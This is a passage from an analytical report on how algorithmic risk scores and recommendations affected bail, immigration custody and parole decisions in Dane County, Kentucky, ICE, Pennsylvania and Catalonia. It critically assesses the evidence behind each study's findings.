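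These results partly reflect the county's cut-offs. Its framework turned the scores into cash bail recommendations for 36% of defendants, while the commissioners used cash bail for 25%. The trial therefore tested the scores and the local policy together, and it can't show that another county's framework would do as badly.

The researchers also looked for the best way to combine the commissioner's judgment with the PSA. For reducing mistakes about new arrests, their best rule was to provide the printout only when the violence flag was on and both scores were fairly high. That rule would have lowered the misclassification rate by just one percentage point compared with never providing the printout.

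They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Its decisions were also harsher than the commissioners' and produced substantially more false positives in every group. The test used a single prompt and a model that newer ones have long since surpassed, so it is only weak evidence about what a language model could do.

### The results after two years

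The 1,891 cases are only around 40% of the trial. Shin, Jiang and Imai warn in *aihuman*, the software package that contains the interim data, that they use the data to illustrate methods, not to draw substantive conclusions. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, an earlier paper by Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) on nearly the same data, also found little overall effect, with some signs that the PSA made decisions milder for women and stricter for high-risk men. Its analysis covered what each defendant would do under every possible decision. This comes closer to addressing whether bail prevents anything, but it requires stronger assumptions than the later method.

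The final report covers all 30 months, with two years of follow-up, and agrees with the interim results. In cases with the printout, 28% of defendants had a new arrest or charge before their case ended, compared with 27% in cases without it. Danser and colleagues also found no significant difference in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. Their conclusion that the PSA "simply had no effect" is slightly too strong. If the full trial had about 5,000 cases, as the interim figures suggest, the 95% interval for the difference in new crime would run from about 1.5 percentage points lower with the printout to 3.5 points higher. That would rule out a large benefit, but not a small benefit or a small harm.

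Danser and colleagues offer two explanations and call both their best guess. The first is that the PSA did not separate risky defendants from safe ones very well in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail before their case ended, the rate of missed court dates rose only modestly with the score. This evidence is suggestive, but the selective labels problem applies here too, because the high scorers who were released may have been safer than those who were not.

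The second explanation is that the choice of bail rarely changed whether defendants misbehaved. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave under one bail decision, such as a signature bond, but not under another, such as low cash bail. If so, even a perfect score could have prevented little misconduct. This also weakens the definition of a correct decision used above. Requiring cash from someone who would be arrested on a signature bond counts as correct, even if he would also be arrested after paying.

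The trial has two other limits. The method assumes that the printout affected defendants only through the commissioner's decision, but defence lawyers could read it, and one might have warned a client about a high score. The same commissioners also heard both kinds of case. If they learned from the printouts which facts to look for, and looked for them in hearings without a printout, the two groups of cases would have become more alike and the trial would have understated the printout's effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that this did not happen and cite some evidence consistent with that.

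The small number of officials is probably a bigger problem for applying the results elsewhere. Thousands of defendants took part, but the decisions all came from the commissioners of one county court. Randomizing the cases makes the comparison fair for those commissioners, but it can't show how officials in another court would respond, and a few people's habits could account for much of the result. Still, the finding isn't unusual. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

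### A city where the tool did better than most judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied many more officials and reached a less favorable conclusion about them. They examined a court in a large, unnamed mid-Atlantic city, where about 60 judges rotated through the shifts. The city had given its judges risk scores since the mid-2000s. The version in the study, introduced in 2016, was also a points tool. It rated each defendant's risk of missing court and risk of a new arrest on separate six-level scales, and it recommended detention for everyone at the highest level for a new arrest, about 16% of cases.

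The release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the cut-off where the recommendation changed from release to detention. As in Kentucky, the risk level changed at the same point, so judges may have been responding to the level as well as the recommendation. Judges overrode 18% of recommendations overall. They detained 12% of the defendants whom the tool recommended for release and released more than half of those it recommended for detention. The tool never recommended money bail, but judges set it in about 47% of cases.

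The economists then asked whether the overrides improved on the tool's recommendations. A judge might override because she wants to release more people than the tool recommends, which isn't a mistake in prediction, so they compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. Suppose she releases 80% of defendants, and 18% of those miss court or are arrested. If releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have led to a rate of 15%, her choices raised the rate by three percentage points.

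The 15% is an estimate, because the judge jailed some of the people the tool would release. As in New York, lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The economists looked at how the failure rate among low-scoring defendants changed as judges released more of them, then extended the trend to the point where a judge would release them all.

On this measure, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% overrode it no better than chance. The other 10% did better, and generally treated white and non-white defendants with the same risk more equally. Angelova and colleagues kept the 90% figure in the later journal version.

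That figure depends heavily on extending the trend. When the economists considered only the best and worst possible outcomes for the people whom judges jailed, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The comparison also assumes that judges care only about missed court dates and new arrests. The law in this city requires that, and the results were similar across kinds of misconduct and groups of defendants, which makes hidden aims a less likely explanation. If the better 10% are drawn from about 60 judges, they are only about six people.

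The commissioners beat the PSA in Dane County, while the tool beat most judges in the city, but the two studies tested different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues judged the PSA at the cut-offs the county had chosen, which made it harsher than the commissioners and led to many false positives. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, much as in the New York simulation, which removed any difference in harshness and tested only who was better at ranking defendants by risk. A tool can rank people better than a judge does and still make worse decisions if its cut-off is badly chosen. The tools also differed, since the city had checked its tool on its own recent defendants, whereas the PSA is meant to work anywhere in the country and may have worked poorly in Dane County.

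### Why officials depart from the recommendation

The better and worse judges in the city overrode the tool about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information the tool lacked. For example, after hearing a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the worse judges became much more likely to detain low-risk people. The better judges largely ignored such cases. They were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, though they had about as many years of experience as the worse judges.

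Fear of blame also seems to matter. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for reelection became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, then soon returned to normal. Missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed. This fits Albright's model, since a release that goes wrong hurts a judge more near an election.

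For the 2023 study *Ghosting the Machine*, Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania about a risk tool for sentencing, and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored it. Some called it useless or a waste of time. Pruss argues that judges ignored the tool because counties had their own customs about presentence reports, the state's sentencing commission had altered the tool after years of opposition, and judges were poorly informed about it, rather than because they distrusted algorithms.

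## Kentucky in 2011 and US immigration custody in 2017: changing the recommendation

The printout in Dane County showed scores and a recommendation together, so the trial could not show which of them influenced the commissioners. Kentucky introduced them separately. Judges there could already learn a defendant's risk level when a June 2011 law added a recommendation based on it. They then released more people without money bail. In June 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains people for deportation, removed "release" from the recommendations its risk software could make, and releases fell by about half. The evidence from Kentucky is clearer because ICE also changed its scoring at the same time.

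### What changed in Kentucky, and what didn't

The law left the 12-question form and its cut-offs unchanged. It recommended release without money bail for defendants at low and moderate risk. It also required the pretrial officer to tell the judge the defendant's risk level during their phone call, which had previously been optional.

The bill was about 150 pages long and covered more than bail. It also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors, so the people who reached a judge after June might have differed from those before. Albright used a Louisville police manual to identify those offences and dropped them from her data. That left more than 130,000 first bail decisions between March 18, 2011, when Kentucky last changed the form's weights, and June 30, 2013. Less than three months of that period came before the law. The records included risk levels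 but not scores, so she calculated the scores from the answers on the form.

### Thirteen points and fourteen points

After the law, judges released defendants just below the high-risk cut-off without money bail 12.7 percentage points more often than defendants just above it. (This and the other gaps here are estimates at the cut-off, based on the trend in scores on either side.) The recommendation can't explain all of this gap, because the officer also calls a defendant with 13 points "moderate" and one with 14 "high", and the share of defendants with a felony conviction jumps from about 40% at 13 points to about 60% at 14.

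Both differences existed before the law too. In the spring of 2011, when no defendant had a recommendation, the gap at the cut-off was already 6.5 points. Albright subtracts one gap from the other:

12.7 − 6.5 = 6.2 percentage points.

Judges released only about 16% of defendants with 14 points without money bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of roughly 40%.

The subtraction works only if the label and the felony convictions would have mattered as much after the law as before it. One reason to doubt this is that officers didn't have to mention the risk level before June. If some judges never heard it, the earlier gap is too small, and part of the 6.2 points is due to the label.

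She estimated how often judges had used the levels by looking at the other cut-off, between scores of 5 and 6, where "low" becomes "moderate". Defendants on both sides of that line had no recommendation before the law and had one after it, so only the label can cause a gap there. The gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after. If it grew because some judges had not been hearing the level, then judges used the level in 7.9 ÷ 9.9, or about 80%, of cases before the law.

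Now let *R* be the effect of the recommendation and *L* the effect of hearing "moderate" rather than "high". The 20% of cases in which judges had not used the level add 0.2 × *L* to the difference she measured, so

*R* = 6.2 − 0.2 × *L*.

Nobody can observe *L* directly, but the earlier gap of 6.5 points equals 80% of *L* plus the effect of the felony convictions. A felony conviction presumably never makes a judge more lenient, so *L* is at most 6.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 8.1. *R* is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40%.

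The range looks more precise than it is because it accounts for one unknown but not for sampling error, which is considerable when the earlier period is under three months long. The 80% is also unreliable because it is based on a two-point difference that is not statistically significant.

Earlier versions of the paper gave larger effects. Albright put the increase at almost 50% in the March 2024 version, a figure McKay repeated in January 2025, and at 40% in another draft. The range of 30 to 40% dates from April 2025. In a curriculum vitae dated that December, Albright (2025) listed the paper as under revision for the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*.

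### The effect away from the cut-off

A simpler comparison covers everyone with a recommendation. It subtracts the change in the release rate for high-risk defendants, which barely changed, from the change for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The table shows these estimates by Albright alongside the estimate at the cut-off.

| Defendants | Released without money bail before the law | Estimated increase |
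|---|---|---|
| All low and moderate risk | 31% | 15 points |
| Score of 0 | 60% | 14.8 points |
| Score of 0, misdemeanor charge only | 66% | about 15 points |
| Score of 13 | 18% | 10.1 points |
| At the cut-off, after allowing for the label | 16% (score of 14) | 4.6 to 6.2 points |

The estimates in the last two rows differ by a factor of about two, even though they cover nearly the same people. The estimate for a score of 13 includes some judges who were hearing the risk level for the first time, which would inflate it, but the gap also suggests that the answer depends heavily on the method. All the estimates are in the same direction.

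Judges still had a lot of discretion. Among people whom the law recommended releasing without money bail, the share released that way rose 15 points, from 31% to 46%, so judges went on demanding money from most of this group.

### Better information or less blame

Albright considers two explanations. The first is that a recommendation gives the judge information about the defendant's risk. If so, it should have changed nothing in Kentucky, where it followed automatically from a risk level the judge already had. The second is that a recommendation makes a visible mistake less damaging to the judge.

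In her model, the judge weighs the expected loss from a release that goes wrong against the expected loss from jailing someone. Suppose a defendant has a 15% chance of missing court or being arrested, and the judge would lose 10 units of reputation if either happened. Suppose too that money bail has a 50% chance of keeping him in jail, which would mean a loss of 2 units for the judge. The expected loss is 1.5 units for release and 1 for money bail, so the judge sets money bail. If the legislature then recommends release, the judge can blame the legislature when a release goes wrong. If that reduces the judge's loss from 10 units to 6, the expected loss from release falls to 0.9, and the judge releases the defendant even though the estimate of his risk is still 15%.

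If this explanation is right, releases should have risen at low and moderate risk and stayed the same at high risk, and they did. The people with a score of 0 and only a misdemeanor charge, about 7% of cases, are a further test. They had no earlier convictions, missed court dates or pending cases, and any judge could learn this within seconds of picking up the phone. The label "low" therefore gave the judge no new information about them, yet their release rate also rose by about 15 points.

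An older study of criminal sentencing gives some independent support for the claim that recommendations themselves affect decisions. As Albright recounts, Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl looked in 2012 at cases in which somebody had miscalculated the sentence that official guidelines recommended. Sentences rose or fell with the mistaken recommendations, even though the mistakes did not change the facts of the cases.

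The inference that the explanation is less blame, because it is not information, is weaker. Rejecting information supports less blame only if there are no other explanations, and there are at least three.

The simplest explanation is that judges were obeying the law. The statute said that courts "shall" release these defendants unless they found a risk of flight or a danger. A judge who takes statutes seriously would release more people after reading it, even if no voter or reporter ever learned of her decisions. The model can't represent this judge because the only harm it includes is damage to reputation.

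A second possibility is that judges followed the recommendation because it took less effort than overriding it, which required a few words on the phone. Even such a small inconvenience can change many decisions when a judge has a few minutes for each.

The third possible explanation is that the recommendation did give judges information. Albright notes that the risk levels are relative, so a judge who hears "moderate" learns that the defendant is riskier than a "low" one, but not how likely either is to fail. When a legislature recommends releasing everyone at moderate risk, a judge might reasonably infer that moderate-risk defendants usually come back. This explanation is less convincing for defendants with a score of 0, because a judge would already expect someone with a clean record to be low risk.

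A general turn towards leniency, by contrast, does not fit. It should have reached high-risk defendants as well, and it didn't.

Fear of blame is still a plausible part of the explanation. Kentucky elects its judges, and *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, the 2024 study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that judges up for reelection became more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote. That finding is better evidence that recommendations protect judges from blame than anything in the Kentucky data, which don't record judges' reasons. Albright's shorter abstract makes the more cautious claim that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions", which would include the discomfort of ignoring a statute as well as the fear of bad press.

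Whatever leads judges to follow a recommendation to release should also lead them to follow a recommendation to detain. The first makes release safer for the judge, and the second makes it riskier. Albright quotes a school therapist who makes the same point about software that flags patients at risk, saying that it is hard to let someone leave once the software has rated them high risk.

### Black and white defendants with the same score

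The March 2024 version of Albright's paper has a section on race that the April 2025 version leaves out. Before the law took effect, judges released Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores at nearly the same rate, 30% and 31%. The recommendation then raised the rate by 9.4 percentage points for Black defendants and by 17.5 points for white defendants. The difference also appears among defendants with identical scores, who all had the same recommendation.

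Black defendants in Kentucky had higher scores on average, 6.4 against 5.3. If judges had followed every recommendation and required money from everyone else, this difference would have made Black defendants 3.3 percentage points less likely to be released without money bail. The actual gap was 9.3 percentage points, so most of it came from judges departing from the recommendations.

But few of the judges seem to have treated their own Black and white defendants very differently. When Albright allowed each judge a separate response to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the difference arose because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation in general. Among 114 judges with enough cases to measure, those whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher responded about 4 points less.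 Black people make up fewer than 5% of defendants in over half of Kentucky's counties and more than 30% in a handful, so differences between counties can add up to a racial gap across the state.

She suggests that judges in racially mixed places expect the recommendation to protect them less from public anger. That is possible, but the relationship loses its statistical significance once she accounts for whether a county is rural. City judges may have responded less for reasons unrelated to race, such as busier courts or more crime in the news. Whatever the reason, a man with 13 points had a better chance of being released without paying bail if police arrested him in a mostly white county.

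### How the change faded

Megan Stevenson, an economist, studied the same law earlier and followed it for longer. She compared release rates over time, so her figures reflect the effects of the whole law, not only the recommendation. Releases without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, according to a July 2020 article in The Intercept. By early 2016 more than half of that increase had disappeared, which Stevenson attributed to judges returning to their earlier habits.

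The legislature had not repealed its recommendation, so a judge in 2016 could use it to deflect blame as easily as a judge in 2011. If protection from blame were the whole explanation, the effect should have lasted, unless the protection depended on voters remembering a law that had been in the news. A fading effect fits better with judges who made an effort to comply with a new statute and then returned to their old habits, perhaps after finding that nobody objected when they overrode the recommendation. However, Kentucky replaced its form with the PSA in July 2013, halfway through the decline and just as Albright's data end, so the comparison isn't clean.

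The effect on the jails was even smaller. In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, also an economist, concluded that Kentucky's reform and a similar one in Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration. Bail orders could still have changed substantially. Suppose that 15 more defendants in every 100 go home without paying, and that 12 of them would have found the money anyway. The orders change for 15 people, but the jail holds only three fewer. The 12 are better off by the amount of their bail, but a legislature worried about the cost of its jails would have hoped for a larger drop in the number of people held.

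The brief also reports that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations, so the average effect of 15 points may describe few of them. Some probably changed their decisions a great deal and others hardly at all, and defendants could not choose their judge.

### Custody without a criminal charge

Immigration detention is civil. ICE holds people while the government decides whether to deport them, and they need not be accused of any crime. An ICE officer, not a judge, makes the first decision about custody, and the officer's supervisor can overrule it. Like a judge setting bail, the officer considers whether the person will disappear and whether they are dangerous. The law requires ICE to detain some people, but ICE may release others, either on bond (which works much like money bail) or under supervision without payment.

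*Manipulating Risk*, by Evans and Koulish (2020), puts immigration arrests at up to 500,000 a year and detentions by ICE at more than 350,000. Since 2012, ICE had relied on a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to recommend whom to hold. It rates each person's flight risk and danger to the public as low, medium or high, and then issues a recommendation. The original four options were to detain without bond, detain but allow release on bond, release, or leave the decision to a supervisor. These recommendations guided officers and supervisors, who could depart from any of them.

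Evans and Koulish were the first outsiders to obtain and publish the program's scoring method. They argue that it reflected the government's enforcement priorities more than any evidence about who would flee or do harm. Kentucky's pretrial service had at least fitted its form to records of who missed court.

### The day the software stopped recommending release

On June 5, 2017, ICE changed the program so that it could no longer recommend release. The same update changed the flight-risk scores and cut the rate of referrals to supervisors by two-thirds. After that, the program recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

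Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, estimates the effect by comparing decisions made just before and just after that date. The share of people ICE released, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. This method assumes that nothing else that affects release, such as the kind of people ICE was arresting, changed abruptly on the same day. That assumption is reasonable for a software update, but it would be wrong if managers had sent out new instructions with the update.

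Before the update, officers overrode well over half of the program's recommendations to release but almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. Hausman knows of no criminal court where judges were so unwilling to override a tool in favour of release. After the update, the program recommended detention far more often, and officers followed those recommendations at only a slightly lower rate than before. Supervisors also became more likely to reverse an officer's decision to release someone against the recommendation.

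Officers would have detained most of these people without the update, since about 90% stayed in custody before it. The update changed about five decisions in every hundred, but that was enough to cut releases by about half.

Hausman says he can't separate the effect of the new recommendations from that of the new flight-risk scores. The drop in referrals to supervisors complicates the result further, because it removed a route to release that didn't depend on the program recommending release. The ICE study therefore shows that these changes together affected decisions, and Kentucky is still the better evidence that a recommendation can affect decisions when the prediction stays the same.

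A Kentucky judge might worry about voters but, unlike an ICE officer, has no boss who can reverse a decision the same afternoon. ICE officers may have seen the recommendation less as protection from public criticism than as a sign of what their managers wanted, and the supervisors' reversals suggest that officers who read it that way were right.

### The New York figures in Velesaca v. Decker

In February 2020 detained immigrants sued ICE in federal court in New York, alleging in Velesaca v. Decker that the agency's New York office had in effect stopped releasing people. Their lawyers at the New York Civil Liberties Union had obtained records of 20,433 custody decisions made between January 2013 and September 2019 through a freedom-of-information request. Hausman (2020), in *Declaration of David Hausman*, analyzed them for the court. He had worked as a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties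 Union until the previous summer, so he was not a neutral party, but his tables give the raw counts, which anyone can check.

Up to June 5, 2017, ICE's New York office released 16% of people outright and set a bond for another 13%. After that date, it released under 2% and set a bond in four cases out of about 6,900. Among people whom the program rated low on both flight risk and danger, the share released outright fell from 40% to 3%.

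These averages make the June 2017 update look more decisive than it was. In 2014, 40% of people got release or a bond, but only 8% did in 2015 and 6% in 2016. Most of the fall came more than two years before the update, under a different president. The program recommended a bond in 21% of cases until February 13, 2015, and never after that date. This change may explain why bonds disappeared, but not why outright releases also fell, from 26% to 6%, when the program could still recommend them. The number of cases halved in 2015, so ICE may have been arresting a different group of people.

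The low-risk group gives a better view of 2017. Subtracting the yearly counts from the totals up to June 5 separates the part of 2017 up to that date from the rest of the year.

| Period | People rated low on both risks | Program recommended release | ICE released outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 331 | 234 (71%) | 179 (54%) |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 (64%) | 29 (23%) |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 (73%) | 47 (42%) |
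| January 1 to June 5, 2017 | 155 | 148 (95%) | 31 (20%) |
| June 6 to December 31, 2017 | 89 | 0 | 2 (2%) |
| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 5 (3%) |

In the first five months of 2017, the program recommended release for almost everyone in this group, but New York officials refused it to four out of five. The release rate had already halved since 2016 even though the recommendations had become more lenient, so officials there had changed their practice before the software changed. The rate then fell from 20% to 2% when the update removed the release recommendation. The update probably mattered too, but officials were already mostly ignoring that recommendation. Hausman told the court that the change in recommendations "precipitated" the change in decisions, which is too strong a claim for New York on these numbers.

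In March 2020 a second article in The Intercept (2020) described the software as rigged to produce detention. ICE maintained that its officers make the final decision. This was formally true, since officers and supervisors could always overrule the program, and supervisors also decided many cases themselves. In 2018 the program recommended detention for only 19 of the 163 people in New York whom it rated low on both risks, and left the other 144 to a supervisor. ICE released five of the 163, so supervisors must have detained at least 139 people whom the program had not recommended for detention.

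That doesn't clear the managers who ordered the update. Each supervisor signed individual decisions, but a 3% release rate across a whole office suggests a common policy, which no detainee could find in a single file and which became visible only in the spreadsheets. The law also didn't require ICE to hold many of these people. In 2018 the New York office refused release in 1,854 cases that ICE had not marked as mandatory detention, more than half of all the people it detained.

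Kentucky's legislators voted for their recommendation in public, so anyone who disliked the results knew whom to blame, whereas ICE changed its policy inside software that outsiders could not see. According to The Intercept, the public did not learn that ICE had removed the "release" recommendation until Reuters reported it in 2018, and records obtained for the lawsuit revealed that the bond option had been removed in 2015. Hausman argues that agencies should announce such changes as they would any other change of policy. The parties in Velesaca later settled, so no trial established how much of the fall in releases came from the software and how much from the people using it.

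## Pennsylvania and Catalonia: parole decisions with a score in hand

ICE's program attached a recommendation to each person's risk levels. Parole officials in Pennsylvania and in Catalonia, a region of Spain that runs its own prisons, have used newer tools that give only a forecast or a risk level, and the officials decide what it means for release. In Pennsylvania, the release rate hardly changed when board members began to see the forecasts. In Catalonia, staff reportedly change the tool's risk level in only a few percent of cases, but neither this figure nor Pennsylvania's release rate shows how much the scores affected decisions.

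### Forecasts for Pennsylvania's parole board

In September 2008, after parolees shot and killed two police officers, Pennsylvania's governor ordered a review of the state's prisons and parole board. After a parolee committed more killings, the federal government paid for a machine-learning tool to help the board choose whom to release. *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2016) evaluates the tool's effects. Berk helped build the tool, so the evaluation is not independent.

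The tool is a random forest, which grows many decision trees with some randomness in each and counts how many predict each outcome. The possible outcomes were an arrest for a violent crime, an arrest for a nonviolent crime, and no arrest. Board members saw the outcome that the most trees predicted and a rating of its reliability, based on how much the trees agreed. A value above 0.5 counted as high reliability and one below 0.4 as low.

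The forecast did not include a recommendation about release. But the board already had a scored interview, a classification of violent offenders and parole guidelines that produced a recommendation, and it kept using all of them. The study therefore measures what a forecast adds to these older tools rather than to unaided judgment.

From July to December 2012, staff often couldn't assemble a prisoner's data before the hearing, so the board decided some cases with a forecast and others without. Cases were not assigned at random, but the two groups were similar in age, race and prior arrests. They differed greatly in current offence: 54% of prisoners with a forecast were in prison for a violent offence, against 34% of those without. The researchers had found that the current offence added little to a prediction once they knew the rest of the record. The board had not fully accepted this, and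 staff gave violent offenders priority for forecasts, so Berk analyzed violent offenders separately.

### The same release rate with different people

Berk focused on 14,283 prisoners at their first parole hearing. The board paroled 62% of those without a forecast and 58% of those with one. He thought the difference was too small to matter much, since the board's membership and the mix of prisoners change anyway.

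The overall release rate can stay steady while individual decisions change in opposite directions, as with cash bail in Dane County. Suppose forecasts lead a board to refuse ten people it would have released and release ten it would have refused. If the first ten each had a 50% chance of arrest and the second ten a 20% chance, the board can expect three fewer arrests at the same release rate.

The next table shows the share of prisoners the board paroled when the forecast was highly reliable. The tool produced a forecast for every prisoner, but for those in the "unseen" columns it came too late for the hearing.

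| Forecast | Nonviolent offence, unseen | Nonviolent offence, seen | Violent offence, unseen | Violent offence, seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrest | 70% | 73% | 58% | 60% |
| Nonviolent arrest | 51% | 52% | 47% | 45% |
| Violent arrest | 54% | 39% | 40% | 41% |

The board favoured prisoners with a good forecast even before it could see the forecasts, because it was reading much the same files that the forecasts were based on. Berk concludes that there is no evidence of a change in the overall pattern, which may be too cautious. When the board saw the forecast, the parole rate was 15 percentage points lower for nonviolent offenders forecast to commit violence, and 18 points lower for violent offenders with a violent forecast of medium reliability. But Berk does not say how many prisoners were in these groups, and the rate barely moved in the other comparable groups.

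To estimate how many individual decisions changed, Berk trained a second random forest to imitate the board's decisions when it had forecasts, then applied it to 5,153 prisoners whom the board had considered without forecasts. The model predicted refusal for 17% of those the board had paroled and parole for 48% of those it had refused. Berk warns against taking these figures literally, but infers that forecasts might have changed a substantial number of decisions.

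Even that inference is weak. Of every 100 prisoners without a forecast, the board paroled 62 and refused 38, and the model projects reversals of about 11 of the paroles and 18 of the refusals, or 29 in all. But Berk's models of the board's decisions were wrong about 30% of the time, which would produce about 29 apparent reversals even if the forecasts had changed nothing. The projected reversals would also raise the release rate to 70%, whereas the board paroled 58% of prisoners when it had forecasts.

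### Fewer arrests after the forecasts arrived

Berk then compared 10,381 people paroled at a first hearing before and after forecasts became standard, allowing for a steady trend. He followed each person for two years. After the change, the odds of a violent arrest relative to no arrest were 34% lower, and the odds of a nonviolent arrest were 19% lower. His figures imply that, of every 100 parolees, about 30 instead of 35 were arrested while under supervision, and that violent arrests fell from 3.3 to 2.3.

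That is a large effect for a forecast the board seemed to use so little. To prevent five arrests per 100 parolees through selection alone, the board would have had to replace about 17 of the 100 with people whose risk was 30 percentage points lower. Berk acknowledges that the result might look too good to be true, but says that board members may have used the forecasts more after the first months, and that the training around them may have encouraged members to look more closely at nonviolent prisoners.

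The comparison also can't separate the effect of the forecasts from that of anything else that changed at about the same time, such as how officers supervised parolees. Berk knew of no such change. The result hardly varied when he tried four starting dates, but the estimates became far less certain when he allowed for a curved trend over time. The fall in arrests is therefore some evidence that the forecasts helped, but weaker evidence than a randomized trial would have given.

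Berk had projected that if the board released only people with a forecast of no arrest, about 27% of them would be arrested within two years, compared with 58% of the people it actually released. He says the board achieved roughly half of the possible reduction. Measured in numbers of people rather than odds, it achieved closer to a quarter, a fall of 14% against a projected 53%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi still listed the tool as in use in their 2026 review, but these results come from when the board was just learning to use it.

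### How Catalan prison staff produce a risk level

Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009. Pascual (2021), in the El País article *RisCanvi*, describes a ten-item screening for everyone who enters prison and a full 43-item version for those who score high. The items include criminal history, education, family support and impulsivity. RisCanvi estimates the risk of self-harm, violence in prison, violent reoffending, any reoffending and breaches of prison leave, and the full version rates each as low, medium or high.

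Antonio Andrés Pueyo, the psychologist who led the design, told Pascual that his team used basic regression on 800 cases and no artificial intelligence. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) identifies the formula as logistic regression, which weights the answers, adds them up and converts the total into a probability. A psychologist in the prison department told AlgorithmWatch that the cut-offs between levels differ by gender, age and nationality (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*). A Spaniard and a foreigner with the same 43 answers could therefore get different levels.

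For *El uso del RisCanvi en la toma de decisiones penitenciarias* (2023), Lorena Alemán Aróstegui, a researcher in criminal law, studied how this works in practice. In 2022 she conducted 20 interviews with department officials, staff at two prisons, judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers. She did not choose them to be representative, but their accounts differ from the official manual in useful details.

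| Step | Official procedure | What staff described |
|---|---|---|
| Write a factual note on each item | Psychologist 14 items, lawyer 13, educator 8, social worker 8 | The same, but some notes are old copies or opinions |
| Rate each item as present, possible or absent | The team together, led by a "validator" | Usually the validator alone |
| Calculate the five levels | Software | Software |
| Correct a level | The team together | Usually the validator, if anyone |

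One validator said she did the second step alone, "which is how you're not supposed to do it", because she had no time to meet the team. Validators have little direct contact with the prisoners, so they depend on the notes. Staff also found several items ambiguous, and some changed an earlier team's notes because they interpreted an item differently, even though the prisoner's circumstances were the same.

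The prison's treatment board can't consider leave, a move to a more open regime or parole without a completed RisCanvi assessment. If the board supports a request for short leave, an office in the justice department makes the decision. A specialized judge, the *juez de vigilancia penitenciaria*, rules on parole after reading a report from the prison. None of them has to follow the risk level, and a prisoner with a high level can still get leave if staff show how they will manage the risk.

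### What a low override rate can mean

The published figures for how often staff change a level come from one official, Jordi Camps, who ran the department's rehabilitation service. He told Pascual that staff change the level in only 1% of cases. He told AlgorithmWatch that the final level matches the algorithm's in "95% of cases, if not more", which would mean staff change up to 5%. Neither article cites published counts. The two figures might be compatible because each assessment produces five levels. If staff changed 1% of levels, and never two in the same assessment, 5% of assessments would contain a change.

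Staff might change few levels because they usually agree with them. One of the two validators Alemán Aróstegui interviewed gave this reason, and it is plausible, since the team supplies the answers the software uses to calculate the level. Carlos Castillo, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi for years, told Pascual that people given the same 43 items predict about as well as the formula. Both score around 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. According to Singh and Castillo, a later user study by Portela, Castillo and colleagues found that laypeople and experts both tend to overestimate the risk of reoffending, and that predictions were most accurate when people followed a structured method but could overrule the model. Even so, people who predict about as well as the formula can disagree with it about particular prisoners, so similar accuracy doesn't prove that staff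 agree with the levels they leave unchanged.

Staff may also defer to a risk level they doubt. A psychologist told Alemán Aróstegui that she could neither explain nor dispute a result because she didn't know how the formula weighted the items. An educator said that a high level made him hesitate over leave, because if it went badly people would call the team fools for ignoring the warning. Albright describes the same fear of blame among Kentucky judges, but here it arose without a recommendation. Some staff said that the level could decide the outcome, particularly for sexual offences.

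Other staff left risk levels uncorrected because the levels didn't matter to them. Most of the staff interviewed sometimes disagreed with a level, but several saw no need to correct it, and one educator said they had enough work already. They could describe the prisoner in their own words in the report and argue for leave whatever the level, so leaving it uncorrected didn't mean they agreed with it or deferred to it.

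Finally, staff can change the answers instead of the level. Two interviewees said that people sometimes worded their notes to make a favourable or unfavourable rating more likely, and one of them mentioned notes on drug use and bad behaviour in prison. To take an invented example, an educator could describe the same incident as "an assault on another prisoner" or "an argument, no injuries", and the validator might rate the item on conflicts with other prisoners differently. One validator said that when she disagreed with a level, she first went back through the notes and ratings to see whether changing one would alter the result, and overrode the level only if that failed.

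Some of these changes must be honest corrections, since validators complained that many notes were poor. Either way, the software then produces the level the validator wanted, and the case counts as agreement. In a hypothetical set of 100 assessments, staff might disagree with the level in 20, then change the answers in eight of those, leave the level alone in nine and override it in three. The override rate would be 3%, although staff disagreed with 20% of the levels. A record of every rating that staff changed after seeing the level would help to separate these cases.

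Staff can also use direct overrides for purposes other than accuracy. The same validator said that people convicted of sexual offences often score as low risk, and that staff raise the level so they can assign them to an intensive treatment programme. The department does not recommend such programmes when all the risks are low. The higher level then stays on the prisoner's record, where someone deciding on leave may read it as a prediction.

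### How often the levels are wrong

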